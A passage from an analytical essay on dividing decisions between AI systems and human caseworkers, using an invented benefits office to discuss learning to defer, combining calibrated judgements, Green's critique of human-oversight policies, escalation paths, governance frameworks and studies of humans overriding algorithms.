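Every example therefore raises the score of the right answer, and every example that a caseworker got right also raises the score of "defer". The scores must add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. With enough data, each score becomes proportional to how often that choice would have been correct.

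For the claims with 60% confidence, the AI's preferred answer is right 60% of the time, the opposite answer 40% and caseworkers 85%. Dividing each figure by their total, 1.85, gives scores of about 0.32, 0.22 and 0.46. The third score, for "defer", is the highest, so the claim goes to a caseworker. For the claims with 98% confidence, the scores are about 0.52, 0.01 and 0.47, so the AI decides. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this penalty leads to the best possible rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

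Training both parts together can help with the limits of real models, because the AI can concentrate on cases that people find hard. In a simulation with two groups of cases and an expert who was strong on one of them, joint training beat the two-step method by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The gain appeared only when Mozannar and Sontag stopped the AI from learning to answer cases that the expert already got right. An AI trained this way would presumably do badly if it had to cover for absent caseworkers.

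They also used real judgements from crowdworkers who had sorted small photographs into ten categories. A typical crowdworker got 95.2% of them right, and the two-step method did no better, at 95.1%. The jointly trained system reached 96.3%, a modest gain, but it also cut the human work by about half. The AI decided the rest of the photographs and got 99.2% of those right.

All these methods need human decisions and correct outcomes for the same cases. An office that knew only its caseworkers' overall accuracy, 89.1%, would not discover that they make more mistakes on cases involving the self-employed. It also cannot treat the caseworkers' decisions as the correct outcomes, because their accuracy would then be 100% by definition.

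Correct answers are hardest to get for refusals. Someone who was wrongly refused and never appealed looks the same in the records as someone who was rightly refused. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, mention the general form of this difficulty, the selective labels problem, in which past human decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. The benefits office would probably have to reinvestigate a sample of old refusals, which is slow and expensive.

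Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *PLACO*, list the need for many expert decisions among the drawbacks of learning to defer. Its designers have tried several ways to reduce that need:

- Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 of their photographs. They used these to train a model that guessed where a person would go wrong on another 50,000.
- Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, because decision-makers tend to share habits.
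- Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, use what a model has learned about other experts to predict a new expert's errors from a small number of past decisions.

Ramgolam and colleagues gave their model as few as 20 labelled examples per expert. They report that a system trained on its predictions rapidly approached the accuracy of one trained on every expert's full record. But their ten experts were simulated, and in the ten-category tests each was always right on eight categories and always wrong on the other two. Caseworkers, whose accuracy may depend on whether the claimant answers the phone, would be much harder to predict. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces how learning to defer has been extended to choosing among several experts. The number of people therefore also matters, because an office that wanted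 to send business accounts to a specialist would need records for the specialist too.

### Who gains from the routing

A rule that makes more decisions correct can still treat some people worse. Madras and colleagues think a deferring system can help with this. If a doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased AI can decide more of that group's cases itself. In their simulations, the deferring systems adjusted to a heavily biased decision-maker in this way.

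Mozannar and Sontag found that routing could also widen the gap in error rates between groups. They trained a classifier to flag hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and paired it with a simulated reviewer. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. The reviewer's gap was 3 points. When the two-step method divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 44.9 points, about twice the classifier's. Joint training brought no significant improvement.

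The benefits office would miss this kind of failure if it tested its AI and its caseworkers separately. It has to measure wrongful refusals by group for the AI and caseworkers combined, after the rule has assigned each case to one or the other.

### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Collecting all this data is tedious, but following whichever of the AI and the caseworker is more confident is not always a safe substitute, even if both give well-calibrated confidence figures. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no decision, such as averaging them, taking a majority vote or following the most confident party. They prove that any such rule will in some situations do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows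 the same one.

An invented batch of 120 claims shows how this can happen.

| Claims | Right decision | Caseworker | AI | Following the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Approve | Approve, 60% | Refuse, 70% | Refuse (wrong) |
| 20 | Refuse | Approve, 60% | Refuse, 100% | Refuse (right) |
| 70 | Refuse | Refuse, 100% | Refuse, 70% | Refuse (right) |

The caseworker and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The caseworker wants to approve 50 claims with 60% confidence and is right on 30 of them. The AI outputs "refuse, 70%" on 100 claims and is right on 70. All 30 of the AI's errors are on claims where the caseworker disagrees, but the rule follows the AI's answer on every one because the AI is more confident. The rule gets 90 claims right, the same as the AI, while the caseworker gets 100.

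If we add another 120 claims with the caseworker and the AI swapped, each gets 190 of the 240 claims right, or 79%. The rule gets 180 right, or 75%, fewer than either.

A confidence figure is an average over all the claims that receive it, so it may be badly wrong for the subset on which the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues point out that even 95% confidence gives no guarantee.

Complete certainty is the exception, because a calibrated party that assigns 100% is always right, whatever anyone else thinks. The office could therefore let the AI decide every claim except those where the caseworker is certain it is wrong, or the other way round. Peng and colleagues suggest this as a workable division of labour, in which one party decides and the other corrects only obvious errors. A caseworker holding a letter that proves the carer lost her job comes close to complete certainty, but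 one who only has a strong feeling about the file does not.

The theorem establishes only that every such rule can fail in the worst case, not how often it will, and it applies to decisions scored by counting errors. It still weakens the case for assistance, because a caseworker who weighs "refuse, 70%" against his own opinion usually does not know how the AI's mistakes relate to his. Peng and colleagues observe that he would face this problem even if he had no biases.

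Supporters of learning to defer have a good reply, most of which comes from Peng and colleagues themselves. The theorem applies to rules that use no information about how the parties' judgements relate to each other and to the truth. Training on past claims with known outcomes provides some of that information. It would also help if the caseworker and the AI made independent mistakes, but nobody can count on that when both read the same tax records.

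The office in the earlier example could reach 94.7% accuracy because it had measured its caseworkers' accuracy separately at each level of AI confidence. With such measurements, sending each group of claims to the AI or the caseworkers, whichever is more accurate on that group, is at least as accurate overall as sending every claim to whichever is more accurate on average. This is guaranteed only while the measurements remain correct, which they would not if the AI became overconfident or caseworkers made more mistakes as their workload grew.

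### What the rule cannot see

The other main problem is that the caseworker may have information the routing model lacks, and more data of the same kind will not solve this. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a routing model makes the best possible choices if and only if it can separate the cases where the person is the better judge from the rest. It only has to determine whether the person's likelihood of being right is above or below the AI's confidence, not the exact likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore advise giving the routing model the AI's confidence as an input. Madras and colleagues did this, but most later systems do not.

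Even identifying the claims that a caseworker would judge better can be hard for a model. The more expert the caseworker, the more finely the model has to distinguish those claims from the rest. A model that could do this perfectly might have learned so much of his expertise that the office no longer needed him.

If a caseworker relies on information that never reaches the model, perfection is usually impossible. Suppose 1,000 claims show the same kind of income gap as the carer's. In 400 of them, the claimant has told a caseworker something useful, such as that a job has ended, and caseworkers decide 95% of these correctly. In the other 600, caseworkers have only the records and decide 50% correctly. The AI decides 70% correctly in each group.

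The routing model's inputs do not distinguish the 400 claims where the claimant had spoken to a caseworker from the other 600. The model can only estimate that caseworkers are right on 68% of such claims on average, slightly less often than the AI, so it sends all 1,000 to the AI, which gets 700 right. If the inputs recorded which claimants had spoken to a caseworker, the model could send those 400 claims to caseworkers and the rest to the AI, and 380 + 420 = 800 decisions would be right. Training it on another million past claims with the same inputs would not produce the extra 100 correct decisions.

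This is awkward for delegation, because one of the best reasons to involve a person is that they know something extra. Mozannar and Sontag had already said that it is hard to identify when to defer without access to that information. One reply is that an imperfect rule can still be useful. The simulated decision-maker in the reoffending test also had hidden information, and the best deferring systems still outperformed both parties.

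Alur and colleagues offer a more specific answer, which is to find where experts know something that algorithms miss. They sort past cases into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can do much to predict which cases will have which outcome. They then check whether experts' judgements still correlate with the outcomes within each group. If so, the experts add information that those algorithms cannot, even if the experts are less accurate on average. If not, the method gives their judgements no weight.

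In a chest X-ray task, Alur and colleagues found that physicians were no more accurate than the algorithms overall, but that their judgement improved predictions in groups that made up nearly 30% of patients. Their method identified these groups in advance. Applied to the 1,000 claims above, it should show that caseworkers approve 68% of people who qualify and only 32% of those who don't (assuming they are equally accurate on both). The office would then learn that its caseworkers know something useful about some of the claims, but not which 400 those are.

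### Merging judgements instead of choosing between them

Nalisnick and colleagues consider combining the two judgements a more natural solution when the person has a lot of information that the model lacks. A combining rule takes the caseworker's judgement as an input, so there is no need to predict whether asking for it would be worthwhile.

Combining the AI's and the person's judgements loses information in a different way. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the merged probability can stay calibrated with respect to the distinctions the AI draws between cases, but generally not with respect to those the person draws. The caseworker gives only a single answer, so "approve" looks the same whether they are nearly sure or wavering. Asking several caseworkers, or the same one more than once, would recover some of this information.

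The rule that weighs the AI's probability by the caseworker's past record also counts any evidence they share twice, which does harm even when the AI's probability is exactly right. Approval from a caseworker who had read only the carer's records would still raise her chance from 30% to 66%.

Experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues fit this account. In one, they combined an AI's output with real people's classifications of photographs, and both saw the same images. The best-calibrated version of the AI never produced the best combined result. In another, the AI examined images of skin lesions, while a simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. This time the best-calibrated AI did produce the best combined result. Combination is therefore most reliable when the person and the AI know different things, which is also when delegation works least well.

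Combining judgements also costs more than escalation. At £20 each, caseworkers' judgements on all 10,000 claims cost £200,000 a month, compared with £60,000 for 3,000 escalated claims. Mallela and colleagues try to reduce this kind of cost by predicting what each person would answer and consulting only those whose answers seem worth paying for. The office could also combine judgements only for the groups of claims where Alur and colleagues' test suggests that caseworkers know more than the records show.

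Sometimes a simpler fix is possible. The office could add a question to the claim form about whether any job has ended in the past three months. The routing model could then use the answer to send the carer's claim to a caseworker, although an AI given the same answer might no longer refuse the claim.

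## The case for making the organisation, not the reviewer, the safeguard

A caseworker who keeps seeing claims like the carer's cannot add a question to the claim form. Someone with authority over the whole process has to notice the problem, decide to fix it and fund the change. Supporters of the third position think managers settle most of what makes a shared decision safe or unsafe before a caseworker opens a file. Managers choose the system, set how many files staff must clear each morning and decide what happens to staff who keep disagreeing with its output.

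Ben Green makes the fullest argument for this position in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He claims that people cannot provide the oversight governments ask of them, and that asking for it anyway makes bad systems easier to adopt.

### Forty-one policies and two flaws

Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on risk-scoring tools. By "human oversight" he means only a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular output, so a review board doesn't count. The documents take three approaches:

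- Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress human discretion. The company behind COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending, says staff should override its score where appropriate.
- Seven require human input to be "meaningful".

In his view, none of them works. An agency can escape the first kind of rule by adding a nominal reviewer, and most of the government systems that cause public anger already have a person making the final decision. The second kind depends on people knowing when to override, but most of the research he reviews suggests that they reject good advice and accept bad advice. American judges, for example, often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them.

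None of the seven documents in the third group defines "meaningful", but Green finds three components in them: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. Reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree, but this doesn't help if they disagree at the wrong times. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

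Part of the problem is the reviewer's job itself. An office buys an AI because it predicts better than the caseworkers, then asks the same caseworkers to check its predictions. Green thinks this is harder than making their own. The reviewer's instructions may also conflict. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that changes none.

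Green's survey shows what policies require, not how reviewers behave, so his first claim depends on the studies he cites, which don't all agree. One evaluation found that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. But Green's argument doesn't require every reviewer to fail. He objects that governments rely on reviewers without first finding out whether they can do the job.

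The second flaw follows from the first. If everyone assumes that reviewers will catch a system's mistakes, an agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have to improve or reject. Green describes how Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that people would review. Both claims can be true, since an AI may be more accurate overall and still make mistakes that a caseworker would spot. But an agency that makes both claims should have to show that its own reviewers spot those mistakes, especially as the reviewers may be blamed for any they miss.

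Better reviewers would not remove this second flaw entirely. Someone who opposes police facial recognition because it expands surveillance will still oppose it even if officers correct every false match, and may find it harder to get people to listen.

### Evidence first, then public approval

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a high-stakes system in writing before using it, starting with whether the system is appropriate at all. He would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For other uses, whether a system is appropriate depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. A trustworthy system has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, which should be stricter when the stakes are higher, and outsiders can examine its code and training data.

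| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy system** | AI decides all or most cases | People decide all or most cases, with AI involved only where research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy system** | People decide all or most cases, with AI involved only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Checking whether a claimant's income is below a fixed limit takes little discretion, but deciding whether her hardship is exceptional takes a lot. Green would let a well-tested AI do most of the income checking, and warns that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse. He objects to using a reviewer to excuse a doubtful system, not to automation in general.

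If people and the AI will share the work, the agency must also show that this improves decisions and that people can oversee the AI. Green suggests starting with quick online experiments on members of the public, then testing practitioners in a lab. After launch, the agency should keep monitoring how staff use the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The benefits office could give its caseworkers 100 old claims with known answers, including 20 that the AI decided wrongly. The share of those 20 that they correct is their catch rate. If they correct six, or 30%, the office can hardly present their review as its main protection against the AI's errors. The office also needs to count how many of the AI's 80 correct decisions they wrongly overturn.

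In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency can use the system. Green takes one model from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018, which the council decides on after a published report and a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests extending the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

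None of the policies Green surveyed required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment, so there were no results to compare with the studies of individual reviewers. He makes a strong case against assuming that human review works, but offers much less evidence that his alternative does.

### What a reviewer needs from an employer

Before testing its reviewers, an office should give them a fair chance of succeeding. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this if and only if four conditions hold:

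- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or the effects it has. An override button that sends the carer's claim to an inbox nobody reads doesn't count.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The caseworker needs to see that the tax record is weeks old, for example.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying alert. Very few people could do so after five hours of routine approvals.
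- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also required for moral responsibility. If an office denies its caseworkers the power or knowledge to prevent a wrongful refusal, it therefore loses much of its right to blame them for it. Overseers seem to feel something similar. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

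The four conditions are more useful for finding faults than for predicting success. Their definitions use words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues left vague on purpose because different jobs need different standards. So whenever a caseworker misses an error, somebody can say afterwards that his knowledge was insufficient.

Even so, the list supports the third position, because an employer controls much of what is on it. Sterz and colleagues discuss 16 factors that help or hinder reviewers, and only a few, such as conscientiousness, are mainly a matter of character. The employer sets the deadlines, provides the training and designs the job. It can also create a conflict of interest, for instance by asking a manager to check that candidates' scores are fair when the same manager must fill vacancies with the best-scoring candidates.

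Accountability can have the opposite of its intended effect. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if only overrides require a written report, a busy caseworker has a reason to agree with the AI. The office could ask for a one-sentence explanation for every escalated refusal, whether the caseworker accepts or overrides it.

The EDPS reaches a similar view by listing 12 common but mistaken assumptions about oversight. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand over unusual cases by itself. Several others concern the employer, namely that reviewers have real authority, know when to intervene and are in a fit state to do it. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's job centres were formally allowed to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited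 this, a problem that more attentive advisers would not have solved.

Much of what the EDPS recommends is ordinary good management, such as decent working conditions, enough time for each case and no punishment for overriding. Some measures are more specific:

- Trainers should show reviewers real examples of the system's mistakes, because direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias.
- For critical decisions, a second person can check the first person's work, or two people can judge the case separately. The second method prevents the first opinion from influencing the other.
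- Employers can test attention during the job. Airport X-ray systems project fictional threats onto images of luggage and tell screeners whether they spotted them. The benefits office could slip old claims with known errors into the queue.

The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment, but it treats human review as one safeguard among several and puts more effort than Green does into improving it.

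### Five jobs in the benefits office

An office could assign the main responsibilities as follows.

| Job | Who does it | Powers and duties |
|---|---|---|
| Own the system | Head of service | Decides whether to use it, sets the triggers, provides enough staff and answers for the results |
| Review claims | Caseworkers | Can contact claimants and override any output without permission |
| Challenge independently | A small quality team that reports to the chief executive | Tests the AI and the caseworkers, and publishes what it finds |
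| Suspend the system | Head of service, quality team or duty manager | Any one of them can stop automated refusals |
| Hear appeals | Officers who had no part in the original decision | Can replace the decision, and report repeated errors to the quality team |

The head of service shouldn't lead the challenge to the AI system. She chose the system and probably has a savings target, so any problems with it would reflect badly on her. The quality team should have no targets for speed or savings, and caseworkers' appraisals shouldn't reward them for agreeing with the AI.

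Stopping automated refusals should be easier than restarting them. A false alarm creates a backlog, but a delay during a real failure means more people wrongly lose their money. One person can therefore order a suspension, but the head of service and the quality team must both agree to a restart. The provider is outside this structure, so the contract must require it to announce updates in advance and help investigate faults.

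This arrangement follows an idea the EDPS takes from Johann Laux, who calls it institutionalised distrust. Laux assumes that overseers may be wrong, biased or self-interested, and borrows safeguards from democratic government. As the EDPS summarises them, organisations should justify their systems, limit or rotate terms of office, involve several people in decisions, keep each body's powers narrow, allow challenges in court and publish how oversight works. In the benefits office, the leader of the quality team might move on after three years, before she becomes too attached to a system she has repeatedly approved.

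### An escalation path that survives a sick day

These people need to know when they become responsible for a problem. The escalation path below uses invented thresholds and time limits, which an office would have to adjust to its own caseload.

| Trigger | Recipient | Time limit | Information passed on | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI proposes a refusal and the income figures differ by more than £200 | Caseworker | 2 working days | Claim, both income figures with dates, claimant's phone number | Claim goes to the duty manager and the refusal stays unsent |
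| 2. Caseworker misses the deadline or cannot settle the claim | Duty manager | 1 working day | The same file, plus any notes and a list of missing evidence | Claimant receives a provisional payment |
| 3. Five overrides or complaints in a week have the same apparent cause | Head of service and quality team | 1 working day | Affected claims, suspected cause, model version and date of last update | Duty manager suspends automated refusals for that group |
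| 4. Someone suspends automated refusals | Provider | 3 working days | Anonymised examples, model version and dates | Caseworkers keep deciding the affected claims, and the head of service invokes the contract |
| 5. Claimant appeals | Appeals officer | 10 working days, or 2 if she may lose her home | Original file, both sets of reasons and any new evidence | Chief executive's office assigns another officer and the claimant receives a provisional payment |

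At the first step, the caseworker should record his own view before he sees the AI's output. The EDPS suggests this order for work that isn't urgent, because it makes automation bias easier to detect.

Suppose the carer's claim reaches a caseworker on Monday morning who is off sick. The duty manager receives it at the end of Wednesday. If she doesn't answer by the end of Thursday, the carer gets a provisional payment before her rent is due on Friday. Just holding back the refusal letter would not help, because a claimant waiting for a decision has no more money than one who has been refused.

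The third step deals with failures like the March update. Once the head of service has received five similar overrides along with the date of the update, she has good reason to suspect the new version and look for other victims.

The last column of the table, which gives the rule for unanswered cases, matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the first trigger sends 3,000 claims a month to caseworkers and each claim takes 20 minutes. Five caseworkers with 120 hours each can finish 1,800. The other 1,200 go to a duty manager who can't read them all, so most of them are decided under that rule.

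If that rule is refusal, claimants go without money because of the staff shortage, and the office has little reason to end it. If the rule is provisional payment, the office bears the cost, and its finance director will soon ask why it has too few caseworkers or such a broad trigger. Some provisional payments will go to people who don't qualify, and the office won't recover them all. It could limit the loss by capping each payment at a few weeks' rent, but it should still bear the cost of failing to respond.

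### What existing frameworks say about these jobs

Organisations can get some help from frameworks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance* (Alibašić, 2026) examines the NIST and ISO frameworks together with the EU's AI Act.

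According to Alibašić, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It calls for organisations to identify the context in which they use an AI, but does not map how people and the AI reach a decision together. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and processes by which an organisation controls its use of AI. It makes leadership accountable and requires impact assessments with proportionate controls, but Alibašić says it doesn't specify how to divide tasks between people and the AI.

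IMDA published Singapore's framework for AI agents in January 2026. An update in May, which drew on feedback from over 60 organisations, kept the framework's four parts. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* lists them as limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and helping end users take responsibility.

Under Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, an organisation should assign responsibilities both internally and to outside parties such as model developers, and its agents should seek human approval at significant checkpoints (CMS, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*). The organisation should also give users a contact point for reporting malfunctions (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched*, 2026).

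| Job in the benefits office | NIST AI RMF, as Alibašić reads it | ISO/IEC 42001, as Alibašić reads it | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the system | Governance is one of four functions | Leadership is accountable | Organisation assigns responsibilities inside and outside |
| Review decisions | Does not map how people and AI decide together | Does not allocate tasks | People approve actions at significant checkpoints |
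| Receive reports of faults | – | – | Users have a contact point |

An office that adopted all three would still have to decide who may stop the system, how long a caseworker has to respond, and what happens if no response comes in time.

### Do the rules govern the joint decision?

Alibašić argues more broadly that NIST's framework, the ISO standard and the AI Act regulate the AI and call for human oversight, but do not standardise how people and AI produce a decision together. He imagines two city governments using the same budgeting tool, one where analysts review every recommendation and another where they review only the unusual ones. Both cities might comply with Article 14 of the AI Act, although the risks differ.

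The claim is too sweeping. The AI Act does regulate a joint decision when it requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately. Outside the three documents he compares, California's privacy rules on automated dismissals and Singapore's checkpoints for agents also govern how a person and an AI decide together. But he seems to be right about most high-risk systems. Article 14 doesn't specify which refusals a caseworker at the benefits office should see first, or whether the caseworker should form a view before looking at the AI's.

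Alibašić proposes filling the gap with standards for how the AI communicates its output, how people and the AI divide and escalate cases, and who is accountable for the result. As a starting point, the AI would lead on cases where its calibrated confidence is at least 85%. Between 60% and 84%, a person would consider the AI's output and document whether they followed it. Below 60%, a person would lead.

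These default thresholds ignore how accurate the person is. In the earlier example, they would let the AI decide the 2,000 claims on which it has 85% confidence, although caseworkers would make 60 fewer errors on them. Alibašić describes the thresholds as illustrative and says each organisation must adjust them. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

### Organisations also approve by habit

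A committee may read no more carefully than a tired caseworker. Councillors who receive a 200-page justification for the twentieth system of the year have a strong incentive to approve it with little scrutiny, particularly if the office has already signed the contract. Green acknowledges that properly involving the public in governing algorithms remains an open challenge.

Organisations can also cause individual review to fail. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. The EDPS also cites experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A safeguard run by the same company may reflect those priorities.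 The EDPS warns that even institutionalised distrust may not work where the organisation's own norms are biased.

This is a good reason not to trust an organisation to check itself, but it is also a reason to divide the jobs. The head of service may want to keep a faulty system, but she can't stop the quality team from suspending it or an appeals officer from reversing its decisions. Institutional approval also gives outsiders more to examine. A caseworker's click reveals almost nothing about how carefully he read a file, while a published justification contains test results that a journalist or claimants' group can dispute.

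Outsiders can also count how many proposals a committee has rejected or changed. A committee that never refuses anything isn't necessarily careless, since offices may submit only their best proposals, but it should have to show what it checked. The reply works only if the challengers have their own budget and somebody outside reads what they publish. Otherwise, the office spends more on a process that still approves proposals without proper scrutiny.

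### The price of waiting for proof

Prior justification also takes time, and the old way of deciding claims does harm in the meantime. In the first invented example, caseworkers made 300 fewer errors a month when they saw the AI's output. If approval takes six months, they will make 1,800 errors that the system would have prevented. The people affected are unlikely to find out, so they won't complain to the committee.

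But the office knows about those 1,800 errors only if it has already tested the system. Until then, for all it knows, the AI could add 300 errors a month, and the office would have to find and compensate the people it had wrongly refused. Green limits the full procedure to decisions above a threshold of importance, so an AI that sorts the office's post wouldn't need it. He also intends the first round of experiments to be quick.

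The office can shorten the wait further by running the AI silently for a month. Caseworkers decide claims as usual and never see its output, while the quality team investigates a sample of claims where the AI and the caseworker disagree. The team also samples claims where they agree, since both may be wrong. This would show how accurate the AI is without putting any claimant at risk. The office would still need the test with old claims to learn how caseworkers behave once they see the output. Meanwhile, it can make improvements that don't need AI, such as adding the question about recently ended jobs.

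Updates are harder to handle. If every new version needs public approval, the office may have to keep using one with known faults for months, but if new versions need no approval, the council's original decision soon applies to a system that no longer exists. Green asks for continued monitoring but doesn't specify which changes should reopen the decision. Before each new version goes live, the office could test it on a fixed set of past claims, including many from carers and people with irregular work. If wrongful refusals rose noticeably in any group, the office would keep the old version, and the provider would have to fix the new one or justify it to the council. That check might have stopped the March update before any letters went out.

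## The case for letting the AI decide alone where it is more accurate

An office that tests a system this thoroughly may find that the system decides claims better than its caseworkers do. In the first invented example, caseworkers who saw the AI's output made 300 more errors a month than the AI alone. If reviewing each of the 10,000 claims costs £20, the office spends £200,000 a month on reviews that increase errors. Supporters of the fourth position would end those reviews. They argue only that reviewers shouldn't override an AI where tests show it is more accurate. They also object that reviewers treat similar people differently.

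### Formulas against experts

The argument is older than modern AI. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what someone will do. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical method, a formula or fixed procedure turns the facts into a prediction. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), about 20 studies had compared the two methods by 1954, and the statistical method had rarely if ever done worse.

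Grove, Zald and colleagues compared formulas with informal judgement in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a later preface to his 1954 book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that informal judgement was more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies.

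Formulas are seldom less accurate than human judgement, but in many studies their advantage is small. Even equal accuracy weakens the case for human review, because a formula costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer for the same case.

Meehl compared ways of combining facts, which leaves open who should collect them. A caseworker who rings a carer and learns that she has lost her job has found something useful, and a formula could take it into account. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and can overrule it, as is usual today. We need studies of overrides in the workplace to find that out.

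### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that were filling similar low-skilled service jobs. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked. The main measure of success was how long recruits stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and half of the recruits left within about 99 days.

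Introducing the test lengthened job stays by about 25%. Hoffman and colleagues then studied 445 managers and 91,000 hires made after the test was introduced, counting how often each manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Managers who overruled the test more often made hires who left sooner. They should have made better hires if managers overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed. The estimates imply that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely overruled the test (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th percentile).

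The firms did not randomly assign managers to overrule the test more or less often, so other differences between managers could explain part of the gap. The records also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined an offer would appear to have ignored the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at months in which a manager had at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain the result. They did not estimate what share of managers improved on the test.

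### The outcomes nobody sees

It is hard to tell whether a manager was wrong to pass over a green applicant, because the firm never hired her and so never saw how long she would have stayed. Similarly, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns whether he would have turned up, and a doctor doesn't see how an untreated patient would have responded to treatment. This is the selective labels problem that made it hard for the benefits office to learn from its old refusals.

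Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise. This check can't cover applicants whom the firm never hired.

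Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared an algorithm with New York bail judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and let an algorithm choose which of them to jail, until as many people were jailed as under a stricter judge. Everyone the algorithm left free had in fact been released, so the researchers knew their outcomes and could compare crime rates without guessing. One of their policy simulations suggests that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The simulation replaces judges with the algorithm, so it doesn't test how judges would use an algorithm's advice.

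### Sixty-two judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most direct test of overrides. It covers 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based score estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested, and the system recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

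A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which is not an error in judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Suppose judges who release 80% of the people below a certain score see 12% of them miss court or get rearrested, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending this trend gives an estimate of 14% if everyone below that score were released. The method works because judges get their cases almost at random within a shift, but it assumes that the trend continues to the last few defendants.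 Assuming the best or worst about everyone in jail would have been useless, because the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could then have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

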